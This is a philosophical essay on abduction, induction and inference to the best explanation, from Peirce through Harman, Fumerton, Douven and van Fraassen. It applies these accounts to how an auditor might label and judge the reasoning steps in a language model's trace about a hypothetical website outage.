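Peirce gave abduction a logical form in his 1903 lectures on pragmatism, in the part published as *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. Slightly paraphrased, it runs:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in line 2 of the schema. Whoever uses the schema must have thought of A before concluding that there is reason to suspect A is true, so this inference can't be where A came from. Yet Peirce had called abduction the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. Igor Douven agrees with Frankfurt in *Peirce on Abduction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Peirce had noticed the problem himself, and remarks directly below the schema that nobody can infer A by abduction until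 the entire content of A is already in the premise.

The Peirce scholar Douglas Anderson replies that the reasoner may arrive at A in the premise and in the conclusion at the same moment, so that the premise comes first in logic but not in time. Mohammadian finds this reply incomplete, because the reasoner could still have thought of A earlier, in which case something other than abduction produced it. He considers Michael Hoffmann's version of the objection more powerful. It holds that the schema describes how A relates to C but not how anyone comes up with A. For example, gravity would explain why the apple fell, but that doesn't tell us how Newton thought of gravity.

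Frankfurt considered reading abduction as a filter that selects which hypotheses deserve testing, rather than as a way of inventing them. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses can account for any fact, and a filter that lets them all through is useless. Douven suggests that a hypothesis makes a fact "a matter of course" only if it explains the fact satisfactorily, which takes more than entailing it, and that perhaps only a handful of hypotheses do so. The filter would then be useful, but applying it requires judging which explanations are satisfactory, and the schema doesn't help with that.

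Mohammadian's own solution divides abduction into two phases. Instinct supplies a few plausible hypotheses, and the reasoner then ranks them by economic rules. Peirce thought of inference as deliberate and self-controlled, so an instinctive phase doesn't seem to belong in it. Mohammadian answers that Peirce found an involuntary moment even in deduction, when the reasoner can't help seeing that the conclusion follows. Mohammadian would drop the schema wherever it conflicts with this reading. Kapitan, in *The Commens Encyclopedia* (2000), also counts both generating hypotheses and selecting some for further scrutiny as abduction. He adds that Peirce needed abduction to have its own kind of correctness, separate from deductive validity and inductive strength, but doubts that Peirce argued for this convincingly.

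Frankfurt's point about the schema applies directly to traces, and an auditor can use it without settling how to read Peirce. The step "Maybe the backup locked the tables" doesn't show where the idea came from, so the auditor can't check its origin as an inference. The auditor can check whether a lock would explain the silence and whether the engineers could test for one with reasonable effort. The auditor can also check whether the model left out an obvious candidate, such as the colleague who was rebuilding the tables, but an omission like that is a fault in the list of hypotheses, not in any one step.

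Peirce expected a short list to include a good guess because he thought that human minds had developed under the same laws of nature that they try to guess. This argument doesn't apply to a language model, so an auditor who wanted to rely on a model's guesses would have to check how its earlier guesses turned out.

### Accepting the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation goes further, because the reasoner ends up believing the hypothesis. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. In Harman's account, the reasoner infers a hypothesis from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any competing hypothesis. Harman also held that induction from observed cases is a special case of this inference. He listed simplicity, plausibility,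 explanatory scope and freedom from ad hoc assumptions as grounds for comparing hypotheses, but declined to work them out. Peter Lipton later described the inference in two stages. The reasoner generates a limited set of plausible hypotheses, then selects the best and accepts it.

Peirce's schema does not involve comparing hypotheses, and Douven notes that his writings on abduction never refer to a best explanation. Peirce came closest to such a comparison in 1878, when he wrote that we adopt a hypothesis partly because the contrary hypothesis would probably have led to different observations. In this respect, his early theory is closer to Harman's than his later one is.

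In *Lowell Lecture VIII*, Peirce says that abduction "commits us to nothing", but he also discusses abduction in the sense of accepting a proposition as true because known facts would follow from it. He saw that this second sense demands much more. He remarks that anyone who presumes to accept a proposition this way would seem to need inside knowledge of God's plans. His general justification is one "of desperation", because a person who never took such a step could know nothing of positive fact.

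When a model accepts an explanation, then, the auditor has to ask which rivals it considered, and whether the chosen explanation is good enough to believe or only better than the others. An explanation that is only better than its rivals, which philosophers call "the best of a bad lot", may still be false. The auditor no longer considers how easily the engineers could test the hypothesis, though this mattered a great deal when the model was only proposing it. The lock log takes a minute to read, which is an excellent reason to look at it but isn't evidence that the backup locked the tables.

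### How AI research took over both meanings

Flach and Kakas (2000) collected essays by philosophers, logicians and AI researchers in *Abduction and Induction*, including work that builds on each of Peirce's two theories. Pei Wang's chapter extends the syllogism, and Flach's covers the logic of hypothesis generation. The editors' interest was partly practical. Their opening chapter, *Abductive and Inductive Reasoning*, explains that they expected abduction and induction to be similar enough to combine in working systems and different enough for the combination to be useful.

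The early theory survives almost unchanged in the line of work that Wang began. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) gives these rules, where S → M means roughly "S is a kind of M" and ⊢ means "therefore":

- Deduction: {S → M, M → P} ⊢ S → P
- Induction: {S → M, S → P} ⊢ M → P
- Abduction: {M → P, S → P} ⊢ S → M

If S is "these beans", M is "beans from this bag" and P is "white things", the rules are Peirce's three orders. A program can distinguish induction from abduction by form alone, because the premises of an induction share their left-hand term and those of an abduction share their right-hand term. But models don't write their traces in this notation, and whoever translates a sentence into it has already decided which type of inference it is.

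Other papers mix the two theories. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the early syllogistic form, but its background section also quotes Peirce's later definition of abduction as "the process of forming an explanatory hypothesis". *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (2026), a paper in formal logic, lists creative, inferential and selective aspects of abduction, and its author remarks that being both creative and inferential seems paradoxical.

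Salimi and colleagues organised more than 60 papers on abduction in AI and found no agreed definition of the task. In some, the model picks the best explanation from a list. In others, it judges a single explanation, writes one from scratch, or supplies a missing fact from which the observation would follow. Researchers have used one dataset, ART, both to test whether models can choose the more plausible hypothesis to connect two observations and to test whether they can write one. A model could be good at choosing and poor at writing, and both scores would count as measures of its "abductive reasoning".

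The survey also cites conflicting results. A 2023 review found that abduction was the easiest of the three types for language models, whereas a 2025 assessment found that models often struggled with abduction but did well at deduction. Salimi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the differing definitions. That is plausible, but the publications are two years apart, so they probably also covered different models.

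Following Lipton, Salimi and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by defining abduction as a process with two stages. It starts with an observation that the model's background knowledge doesn't readily account for. In the generation stage, the model produces candidate hypotheses, either by recalling a familiar pattern or by making up something new. In the selection stage, it compares the candidates on grounds such as simplicity, coherence with what it already knows and predictive power, and picks the best one. Researchers can then say whether their task tests generation, selection or both. Salimi and colleagues apply the definition to individual steps, and they expect longer stretches of reasoning to mix abductive steps with retrieval, deduction, verification and choices of action. An auditor could therefore adopt their scheme fairly easily, by replacing the label "abduction" with two labels,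 "generation" and "selection".

That would be an improvement, but a model can select a hypothesis without accepting it. "The backup is the most likely cause, so check the lock log first" compares candidates and picks h*, but only as the best one to test. The difference doesn't matter in a multiple-choice benchmark, where the model has to pick an answer even if the evidence doesn't justify believing it, but it can matter in an outage, where an engineer may act on the answer. The auditor still has to find out whether the model picked the hypothesis to test it or accepted it as true.

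### A proposal and an acceptance in the same words

Suppose the outage trace contains this sentence:

> The database went silent the moment the backup started, so this looks like a table lock.

The model's explanation is reasonable as a proposal, because a lock would make the silence unsurprising and the engineers can check for one in a minute. But the model has no good grounds for accepting it, since its only evidence is a coincidence in time, and it hasn't considered any other explanation or opened the log. "Looks like" could mean that the model is proposing the explanation or that it has accepted it. Peirce's standard doesn't settle which. He wrote in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* that an argument is "none the less logical for being weak", so long as it doesn't pretend to strength that it lacks, and the model's wording leaves unclear whether it is doing so.

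The lines that follow may show whether the model was proposing the explanation or accepting it. It was proposing if it goes on to open the lock log, and accepting if it switches off the nightly backup and closes the incident. But the model may also write twenty lines about something else and then begin a sentence with "Since the backup locked the tables". An auditor who checks each step separately would pass the original sentence as a reasonable hypothesis and the later one as a valid deduction from its premise, and would find no step in which the model accepted the explanation.

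## Whether induction and abduction are distinct kinds

A model that accepts a conclusion without proving it may have generalised from cases or compared explanations. An auditor who labels the first "induction" and the second "abduction" assumes they are distinct, which philosophers dispute. Some treat induction as a special case of inference to the best explanation, others try to reduce inference to the best explanation to induction, and deductivists hold that both are deductions with unstated premises. The dispute concerns abduction in the sense of accepting an explanation, because someone who only proposes a hypothesis hasn't yet drawn a conclusion to compare with an inductive one.

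### Generalising as a kind of explaining

Harman's 1965 paper, translated as *Inferencia a la mejor explicación* (2016), is about enumerative induction, the inference from "every A observed so far was a B" to "every A is a B" or "the next A will be a B". Harman denies that this is a justified form of inference in its own right. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who generalises from cases also knows other things about the situation, and these sometimes justify the generalisation and sometimes don't.
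2. The generalisation is justified when "every A is a B" is a better hypothesis, on all the evidence, than rivals such as "someone rigged the sample".
3. Accepting a hypothesis because it accounts for the evidence better than its rivals is inference to the best explanation.
4. So every justified generalisation from cases is an inference to the best explanation.

In step 2 of the outage trace, the model infers from thirty backups at 02:10 that last night's backup also started at 02:10. On Harman's account, the model should compare two hypotheses, that the backup kept to its pattern and that something changed. If the engineers edited the schedule yesterday afternoon, the inference is poor even though all thirty earlier backups started at 02:10.

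Harman thinks induction can be reduced to abduction, but not the reverse. A detective who concludes that the butler did it has no run of similar murders to generalise from, and the physicists who inferred that atoms exist had never observed one. Harman doesn't claim to prove that no complicated set of inductions could lead to these conclusions, but he leaves it to his opponents to produce one.

Harman adds an argument about knowledge. Suppose a misprint in a reference book turns a false sentence into a true one. A reader who trusts the book gains a true and justified belief, but we wouldn't say that the reader knows it. Harman argues that the reader relied on a false intermediate conclusion, that the sentence is there because the author believed it. This conclusion is an explanation, and someone who had merely counted how often the book was right in the past would not have needed it. The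 same applies to an engineer who reads the correct time off a log whose clock has stopped.

*Smart Inductive Generalizations are Abductions* (Josephson, 2000), in Flach and Kakas's collection, defends a similar thesis and limits it to "smart" generalisations, much as Harman limits his to justified ones. The restriction is reasonable in a theory of good reasoning but awkward for an auditor, who most needs a label for the careless generalisations. If a model has seen two backups start at 02:10 and concludes that all of them do, the step has no type under either thesis. Salmon's definition of deduction has the same defect, because it covers only valid arguments.

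The best-known objection to Harman is that generalisations are poor explanations. Weintraub (2012), in *Induction and inference to the best explanation*, agrees with Robert Ennis, who argued in 1968 that "All ravens are black" hardly explains why the ravens he had seen were black. A real explanation might mention their genes, and people were confident that ravens are black long before anyone knew about genes. Harman can call the generalisation explanatory only because he counts every merit of a hypothesis, including simplicity and plausibility, as part of how well it explains. Weintraub considers this an odd use of "explanatory", since an explanation should help someone understand what it explains.

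Weintraub nevertheless defends Harman's conclusion with a different argument. "All ravens are black" may not explain why ravens are black, but it helps to explain why an observer has met only black ones. Similarly, if someone draws many balls from an urn and all are red, the hypothesis that the urn holds only red balls explains the uniform draw, whereas "it was chance" does not. Weintraub admits that some rival hypotheses explain the observations just as well. Perhaps there are plenty of white ravens, but only black ones live in the places the observer visits. She rejects this hypothesis because it is less probable, and holds that the inference is still explanatory so long as explanation contributes something to the choice between hypotheses. That seems right, although in this case the two hypotheses explain the observations equally well, so the choice between them depends only on plausibility.

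Weintraub's more original argument starts from gaps in experience. She has often watched a flame from across a room without feeling any heat. She therefore hasn't observed heat from every flame she has seen, so strictly speaking she lacks the premise for an enumerative induction. She still concludes that all flames are hot, because heat dissipates with distance and this explains why she didn't feel it. By contrast, if she sometimes eats cheese and gets no migraine, she can't suppose that she had a migraine but didn't feel it, so the case counts against "Cheese always gives me a migraine". Whether a case is a gap or a counterexample depends on which explanation of it is best.

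This affects how an auditor should read even a plain report of frequencies. Suppose the backup's log has entries for only 27 of the 30 nights because the logging service was down on the other three. The model might still write that the backup started at 02:10 "on each of the previous 30 nights". This apparent count relies on an explanation of the three missing entries, namely that the backup ran but was not logged. An auditor who labels the step "induction" and checks only the sample size would miss that explanation.

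Even if Harman is right, a good generalisation in a trace may not be an abduction. Weintraub adopts his later wording, from 1968, that whenever an induction justifies a conclusion, "the same conclusion can be reached by inference to the best explanation". A given reasoner may still have reached the conclusion another way. Weintraub says she is describing the standards people implicitly accept, not the inferences they actually make.

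*Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on how scientists interpret experiments, emphasizes this difference. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz had suggested that someone who sees sandal prints on a beach unconsciously scans millions of remembered scenarios and discards the implausible ones. One physically possible alternative is that foot-shaped portions of the sand decayed radioactively. But a beachcomber who has never heard of radioactive decay can't have ruled it out, consciously or otherwise. Whether a reasoner considered any rival explanations is an empirical question, which can't be settled by showing that the conclusion was justified.

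### Explaining as a kind of generalising

Fumerton, in *Induction and Reasoning to the Best Explanation*, published in 1980, also starts from footprints on a beach, and tries to reduce explanatory inference to induction. His argument has this structure:

1. People accept the inference "There are footprints here; if a man had walked here, there would be footprints; so a man walked here."
2. They reject the same inference about a cow wearing shoes, although it has the same form and its premises are equally true.
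3. So they must accept the inference about the man because of something unstated, namely that in the vast majority of known cases people made the footprints.
4. With this premise added, the inference is an ordinary induction from an observed correlation.
5. So acceptable inferences to an explanation are really inductions, or combinations of induction and deduction.

Induction and deduction can be combined when no frequency settles the matter directly. Most footprints aren't Jimmy Carter's, so Fumerton can't infer from frequency alone that Carter made the prints on a beach. But if he knows that he and Carter are the only people near the beach, and that he hasn't walked on it himself, he can infer by induction that a man made the prints and then deduce that it was Carter. An auditor could treat step 3 of the outage trace similarly. Past incidents might show that a database that stops responding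 during a backup nearly always has either locked tables or a failed disk. The clean log then rules out a failed disk, provided that failed disks always leave errors in the log.

People who think explanatory inference is a separate kind will say that this leaves out the comparison of hypotheses. The philosopher Paul Thagard had proposed comparing them by how many kinds of fact they explain, how few special assumptions they need, and how closely they resemble explanations already accepted. Fumerton answers that it would be nice if theories that meet these criteria were true, but what matters is whether they are more likely to be. If theories that people have confirmed without using the criteria tend to meet them, there is an inductive reason to trust the criteria, and if they don't, the criteria are discredited.

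Weintraub calls Fumerton's argument a "non sequitur". Even if only a good track record can justify a preference for simple explanations, someone who prefers an explanation because it is simple is relying on its simplicity, not on a count of past cases. Fumerton concedes a closely related point. People could confirm by experience that deductive rules are reliable, but nobody would conclude that deduction is a kind of induction. He still thinks his argument makes a separate explanatory method look unnecessary, but this is much weaker than showing that people don't use one.

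Unobservable things are also a problem for the reduction, because nobody has watched electrons and their effects occur together. Fumerton replies that philosophers still dispute whether such things exist in the full sense, and that complicated inductions may support some of them anyway. A failure that has never happened before raises a similar problem in everyday cases. If the shop installed new backup software yesterday, there is no record of how often it locks tables, but the model can still reason from how the software works to what a lock would do. Someone could reconstruct this reasoning as a set of connected inductions about other software, but the reconstruction might have little to do with the trace.

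### The grey elephants

Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats induction and abduction as distinct. On his account, an induction relies only on frequencies, whereas an abduction appeals to explanation, implicitly or explicitly, and may also rely on frequencies. His example of an induction is that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so she speaks both. The premises make the conclusion likely without explaining anything.

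His example is a person who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, and infers that all elephants are grey, because that would best explain these observations. This inference is an abduction even though the evidence is statistical.

Two visitors to a wildlife park might both write, "All forty elephants I have seen were grey. So all elephants are grey." One simply extends the observed pattern to all elephants. The other reasons that if some elephants were a different colour, she would probably have seen one by now, and that the best explanation of her record is that no such elephants exist. By Douven's criterion, the first visitor has made an induction and the second an abduction, but a labeller who has only the text can't tell which is which.

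Harman's followers can challenge the word "implicit" in Douven's criterion. Anyone who generalises from forty elephants assumes that the park didn't paint them. If this assumption is an implicit appeal to explanation, almost all sensible induction counts as abduction, and Douven's view comes close to Harman's. If it isn't, Douven needs to explain how much the reasoner must have in mind. His own examples of everyday abduction make the distinction harder to draw, because they include believing what people tell us and working out what they mean, which he thinks usually happens unconsciously.

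The criterion could still describe the difference correctly, but it places that difference in the reasoner and not in the written reasoning. Checking whether new information can overturn the conclusion doesn't reveal the difference either, since both types of inference can be overturned that way. A more specific test might do better. Suppose the model learns that there is no automatic schedule and that an operator started each of the thirty backups by hand. The frequencies are unchanged, but a model that had relied on the explanation "a scheduler runs it" has lost its reason for expecting a thirty-first. If the model then became less confident, that would be some evidence of abduction, though not conclusive, because a sensible reasoner who had at first relied only on the count might become less confident too.

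AI researchers who wanted programs to perform abduction met the same difficulty. Larrosa and Cortés (1995) found the classical definition "very ambiguous" about whether an inferred rule is abductive or inductive. Earlier researchers had avoided the problem by not letting abduction produce rules, but Larrosa and Cortés proposed a formalism that allows it.

An auditor could follow the older convention and call every inference to a general rule an induction. Both elephant inferences would then be inductions, and labellers could see this from the text. But the label would describe only the form of the conclusion. It would no longer show what the reasoner relied on, which determines whether it makes sense to ask about rival explanations. The convention also does not help with the thirty backups, because the conclusion there is about a single night.

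### Every inference as a deduction

Deductivists reject the choice between induction and abduction. Silva (2023), in *Coherence of Inferences*, a draft paper, takes an unusually radical line:

1. Everyone who reasons aims to be coherent.
2. Patterns such as modus ponens (if A then B; A; so B) are not kinds of inference but requirements that a coherent inference has to meet.
3. To infer coherently is therefore to take the premises as sufficient evidence for the conclusion, within some range of possibilities.
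4. So every inference is deductive.

Silva argues that the usual examples of induction turn out, when examined, to be other kinds of inference. Europeans once inferred that all swans are white from the white swans they had seen. If they also assumed that all swans are the same colour, the inference was valid, and the black swans that Willem de Vlamingh found in Australia in 1697 refuted that assumption. Similarly, Silva thinks that someone who draws 5,000 red beans from a bag can infer nothing about the next bean without some idea of how the colours are distributed, and that getting this idea takes an "abductive leap". Silva and Harman both say that inductions are abductions, but by abduction Silva means creating a hypothesis, not selecting the best one.

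Marie Curie's inference about radium chloride is the hardest of his examples to label. From a tenth of a gram, she inferred what kind of crystal the substance forms, on the principle that all specimens of a chemical form the same sort of crystal. Many philosophers call her inference an induction because the principle has exceptions, but would call it a deduction if the principle had none. Silva quotes the philosopher John McCaskey's comment that if Curie had drawn ten such inferences from ten chemical laws without checking which laws have exceptions, she wouldn't have known which of her inferences were deductions. Similarly, when a model applies ten rules about databases, neither the model nor a person labelling its trace can identify the deductions without checking which rules have exceptions.

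In *The Justification(s) of Induction(s)*, Catton argues differently for a related view, which he calls a "disappearance theory of induction". He holds that an inductive inference draws together many reasons, most of them tacit, but is not itself an argument, and that the underlying arguments are all deductive in form.

The main difficulty for Silva is that the added premise, that all swans are the same colour, needs support of its own. Before 1697, a European could point to the swans seen so far, or to other species of bird, but neither guarantees that the premise is true. Supporting it therefore still requires an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. It is also doubtful that people who reason coherently always take their evidence as sufficient. An engineer who writes "The backup probably locked the tables" seems not to, and is not being incoherent.

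If deductivism were correct, every step an auditor examines would have exactly one type, but only because deduction would be the only type.

### Which of these disputes change a label

Several of these arguments are about what ultimately justifies people in going beyond their evidence, and an auditor can set them aside. The philosopher David Hume argued that every induction assumes that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this assumption without circularity. Weintraub shows that treating induction as inference to the best explanation doesn't avoid this problem, because explanatory inference assumes that nature is explicable, and a matching argument shows that this can't be justified without circularity either. Engineers who doubt a diagnosis of their outage don't need to answer Hume first, or to know whether the preference for simple explanations rests on experience or whether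 laws explain their instances.

Harman's reduction can be harmless too. He says in a note that he doesn't mind people talking of enumerative induction if they recognise it as a special case of inference to the best explanation. An auditor could still sort that special case from the rest, just as one can sort squares from other rectangles. Only the rule that each inference has exactly one type would need to change. A justified generalisation would strictly belong to both types, so the auditor would record the narrower one, induction.

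The labels do change if an auditor turns each account into an instruction for labellers. Applied to two steps of the outage trace, the instructions give these results:

| Account | Thirty backups at 02:10, so another last night | Unresponsive database and clean log, so locked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Harman | Inference to the best explanation, if justified | Inference to the best explanation |
| Fumerton | Induction | Induction, perhaps with a deduction to exclude the disk |
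| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Douven) | Either, depending on what the model relied on | Inference to the best explanation |
| Silva | Deduction | Deduction |

An auditor can choose one account and write it into the instructions, so that two labellers don't disagree just because one follows Harman and the other Fumerton. Douven's account is the natural choice for an auditor who wants all three types, because it keeps induction and abduction separate and fits how most philosophers use the words. It clearly classes the inference about the locked tables as abduction, since the model writes that a lock "would explain both" the silence and the clean log.

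It gives no answer for the thirty backups, and the result of the audit can depend on which label the auditor picks. The step looks strong as an induction, because all thirty cases agree and there is no sign that last night was different, but it looks careless as an inference to the best explanation, because the model's reasoning includes no explanation and no comparison with rivals.

So even for steps that are plainly inferences, the premise that every step belongs to exactly one type may be true of the inference a reasoner makes, but it isn't true of the written step, because two inferences of different types can have the same premises and conclusion, word for word. To avoid guessing, an auditor could add a label for steps that go beyond their premises on a basis that isn't written in the trace. The less often models write out what they are relying on, the more often labellers would need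 this label. In the outage trace, they would need it for one of the three steps.

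## Whether the type of an inference settles how to judge it

An auditor labels a step in order to know how to test it. Logic teachers have long recommended the same procedure. Ennis (2001) describes a strategy in which the reader decides what type of argument a passage contains and then applies the standards for that type, and he notes that John Woods and Douglas Walton stressed the need to classify before evaluating. The textbook chapter *Evaluating Arguments* distinguishes deductive, inductive and abductive connections between premises and conclusion, "each with its own rules for evaluation". In outline, the usual rules are these:

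| Type | Usual standard | Faults to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Validity: the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true | A possible situation with true premises and a false conclusion; a word that changes its meaning along the way |
| Induction | Strong support from a representative sample | Too few cases; a biased way of choosing them; a relevant difference between them and the new case |
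| Inference to the best explanation | Superiority over rival explanations | An overlooked rival; evidence that the hypothesis leaves unexplained; a winner that is itself a poor explanation |

Hypothesis generation has a much easier standard, since a proposal only has to be worth testing.

These faults differ. Nobody can repair an invalid proof by collecting more cases, or a biased survey by rewording it. But the second premise of the argument for auditing by type also requires that an auditor who knows a step's type need no other information to choose the test.

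### One diagnosis under three labels

Suppose the shop's website goes down again a month later, and the model writes:

> In 18 of the last 20 outages, the cause was an expired certificate. So an expired certificate caused this one.

A certificate is a file that proves a website's identity to browsers. It has an expiry date, after which browsers normally refuse to connect.

The step is invalid as a deduction, because two of the last twenty outages had other causes and this one could too. As an induction, it has support of 0.9 if the auditor takes the past frequency as the probability. The auditor might worry about the small sample, since 18 in 20 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 70% to 97%, but would probably pass the step. As an inference to the best explanation, it is unfinished, because the model's reasoning includes no other possible cause to compare with the certificate.

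Now add a line from the server's log. It records that a customer's browser completed a secure connection two minutes into the outage. Suppose such a line turns up with probability 0.05 if the certificate has expired and 0.6 otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

> P(expired, given the line) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.105 ≈ 0.43

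Out of 200 outages, about 180 would come from expired certificates, and 9 of those would have the line in their logs. Of the other 20, 12 would have the line. So of the 21 outages with the line, only 9 would come from expired certificates.

An auditor who labelled the step "abduction" would have looked for evidence that favours a rival diagnosis. But a competent auditor who labelled it "induction" would also have considered the log line, because reasoning from frequencies also requires using all the relevant evidence one has. An auditor who neglected this requirement and checked only the sample would have passed a diagnosis that is more likely false than true.

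Hitchcock's *Deduction, Induction and Conduction* uses a poll to illustrate how evidence left out of an argument can undermine it. In January 1977, Gallup asked 1,043 Canadians whether their government should negotiate special agreements with Quebec to prevent it from separating, and 47.4% said yes. Hitchcock imagines that a rival magazine ran an identical poll at the same time and got 43.2%. Every premise of the argument from the Gallup poll would still be true, but anyone who knew of both polls should pool them, which gives 45.3%. The range that seemed 95% probable on the Gallup poll alone would no longer have that probability.

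In the same way, an auditor of inductions should ask what share of past outages with the log line came from an expired certificate. In a long enough record, the answer would be 43%, and the auditor would find it by counting, without considering what explains what. The shop's record is too short for this, because only about two of its twenty outages would have the line. The auditor therefore has to estimate the probabilities from knowledge of how browsers treat certificates. The two methods differ in practice, but both estimate the same number.

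Bayes' rule does not belong to abduction either. As Douven points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Bayesian theory of evidence makes no reference to explanation. Lipton thought that judgements about explanation could help a Bayesian choose the probabilities to start from, which here are the 0.9, the 0.05 and the 0.6. Once the auditor has those numbers, the label given to the inference makes no difference to the answer.

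### The best of a bad lot

A label of "inference to the best explanation" also leaves the auditor with a choice of standards. The rule in many textbooks is to infer that the candidate that explains the evidence best is true. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that this may lead people to believe "the best of a bad lot". His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoners can compare only the explanations they have thought of.
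2. The rule is reliable only if the best explanation of all is usually among these.
3. People hardly ever consider every possible explanation, and there is no reason to think that they have a special gift for including the best one.
4. So the rule isn't reliable.

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that the planet Uranus didn't follow the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Someone who could think only of faulty observations and a faulty theory would have chosen a false explanation, however carefully they compared the two. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier instead suggested there was another planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune.

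One reply to van Fraassen is to guarantee that the list contains the truth by adding a catch-all, "none of these". Douven finds this of little use because the catch-all predicts almost nothing, so nobody can tell how well it explains the evidence. The certificate calculation has a catch-all too, since "otherwise" covers every other cause of an outage. The figure of 0.6 is therefore only as reliable as the engineers' knowledge of those causes. If the real cause is one that none of them has thought of, they don't know how often it would produce the log line.

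Other philosophers have changed the rule. Alan Musgrave and Lipton require the best explanation to be good enough, as well as better than its rivals. Theo Kuipers keeps the comparison but lets the reasoner infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others.

These rules can give different results for the same step. Suppose the two outages without an expired certificate came from a full disk and a faulty router, and that each of these would produce the log line with probability 0.6. Given the log line, the certificate has a probability of 0.43 and the disk and the router have about 0.29 each. If the auditor ranks explanations by probability, the certificate is still the best, and the textbook rule permits the model to conclude that it caused the outage. Musgrave and Lipton's rule doesn't, unless 0.43 is good enough. Kuipers's rule would support at most a comparative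 conclusion, which isn't what the model wrote.

Douven considers it an open question which of these rules people ought to follow. He and Patricia Mirabile found some evidence that people use something like the "good enough" version, at least in some contexts, but that doesn't show that an auditor should use it. So even an auditor who is certain that a step is an inference to the best explanation may not know whether to accept it.

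### Kinds of standard instead of kinds of argument

Some philosophers would stop classifying arguments as deductive or inductive but still test them for validity and strength. *The Great Divide* quotes Brian Skyrms's textbook *Choice and Chance* on this point. Skyrms held that deductive validity and inductive strength are two standards for the link between premises and conclusion, and that logic can study both without sorting arguments into two kinds. Hitchcock, who defended this view in 1980, held that the main question about any argument is how strong that link actually is, and that what the arguer claimed or intended is at best a clue to which test to try.

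This would spare an auditor most of the trouble of deciding where deduction stops. The certificate step is invalid, and its support is 0.9 from the record alone and 0.43 from the record and the log line together. This holds whether the model meant to give a proof, a generalisation or an explanation.

Hitchcock's critics replied that he still had to say when each standard is appropriate, and that if validity is the right standard for some arguments and inductive strength for others, he has only renamed the two types of argument. Hitchcock conceded the point, but Goddu thinks he was wrong to. Goddu argues that an argument can meet several standards at once, just as a student can have a 93.4% average and also be on the Dean's List, and that the appropriate standard depends on the situation in which someone uses the argument, not on the argument itself.

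By Goddu's definition, premises adequately support a conclusion in a context if and only if they support it at least as strongly as that context requires. He imagines a prosecutor whose evidence puts the defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, until the defence shows that the gloves from the crime scene don't fit. The jury in the criminal trial should now acquit. But a jury that hears the same argument in a civil trial, and also learns about the gloves, may still find against the defendant, because a civil case requires only that the evidence favour one side. The argument is word for word the same in both courts, so its type can't explain why it is adequate in only one.

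The same goes for the outage. If the engineers can renew the certificate in a minute and renewing it does no harm, a probability of 0.43 is ample reason to try, but not enough to close the incident. Goddu thinks the required strength should depend largely on how bad it would be to accept a falsehood or reject a truth, and we can't learn either from the form of the inference.

A defender of the labels can answer that an inference's type settles how to measure its support, even if the context settles how much support is enough. This version of the premise is more plausible, and Goddu says little against it because he leaves the methods for measuring support to others. Testing every step against every standard also takes longer than running one test, but an auditor can save much of that time by checking for validity first. A valid step has enough support in every context, so the auditor can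 go straight on to its premises.

An auditor loses something by ignoring what sort of support is claimed for a step. Suppose the model had written that the record "proves" the certificate expired. On Goddu's definition, the argument might still be adequate for deciding what to try first. Hitchcock would discount the exaggeration, but it matters in an audit because engineers may act on the word "proves". The auditor can record it by comparing the strength of support the wording implies with the strength the evidence provides, without deciding whether the step was an induction or an abduction.

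Skyrms put all arguments on one scale, with valid ones at the top, degrees of inductive strength below them and worthless ones at the bottom. Werner (1977) argues in *Frequencies and Beliefs* that inductive arguments don't belong on a continuum with valid ones. The certificate example gives some reason to agree with him, because one log line more than halved the support for the conclusion without making any premise false, which can't happen to a valid argument. An inductive argument with support of 0.999 therefore isn't just a slightly weaker version of a valid one.

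Govier asks why there should be only two standards. Hitchcock's list of what comes under inductive strength includes confirming hypotheses, arguing by analogy, generalising from samples, finding causes by controlled experiment and weighing reasons for and against. She can't see what these have in common, and suspects philosophers put them together only so that every argument would have a standard. She also thinks we develop a standard because there is a substantial group of arguments to apply it to. If that is right, Skyrms can't separate standards from types of argument as cleanly as he wants.

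Hitchcock later came to accept that there might be more standards, because there may be further types of support, notably from considerations that are relevant but not conclusive (Hitchcock 2017). A standard for these would need a test that none of the three usual standards includes. In his earlier reply to critics, he thinks that once someone has written out all the assumptions in such an argument, the only ways to object are to deny a premise or to cite another consideration. So if the model's argument is for restoring yesterday's version of the shop's software, the auditor should look for reasons the argument leaves out, such as a security flaw in the old version.

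### Facts that license an inference

A longer list of standards would help only if an auditor could apply each one in the same way to every subject. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, denies that this is possible for any inference that goes beyond its premises. He compares two:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C. So all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C. So all samples of wax do.

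The two inferences have the same form, but chemistry books rely on inferences like the one about bismuth, while the one about wax is very weak. John Stuart Mill thought anyone who could explain this kind of difference would have solved the problem of induction. Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures.

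Norton argues that the standard for induction can't be fixed by requiring the samples to come from a uniform class, because nobody can say what "uniform" means in general. Either the definition mentions particular facts about things like bismuth and wax, and so doesn't apply everywhere, or it amounts to "the sort of class that one can generalise about", which is circular. *A critical look at “critical thinking”* (2013) likewise holds that judging an inference from observed cases requires information about the properties involved, how someone selected them and how much they vary.

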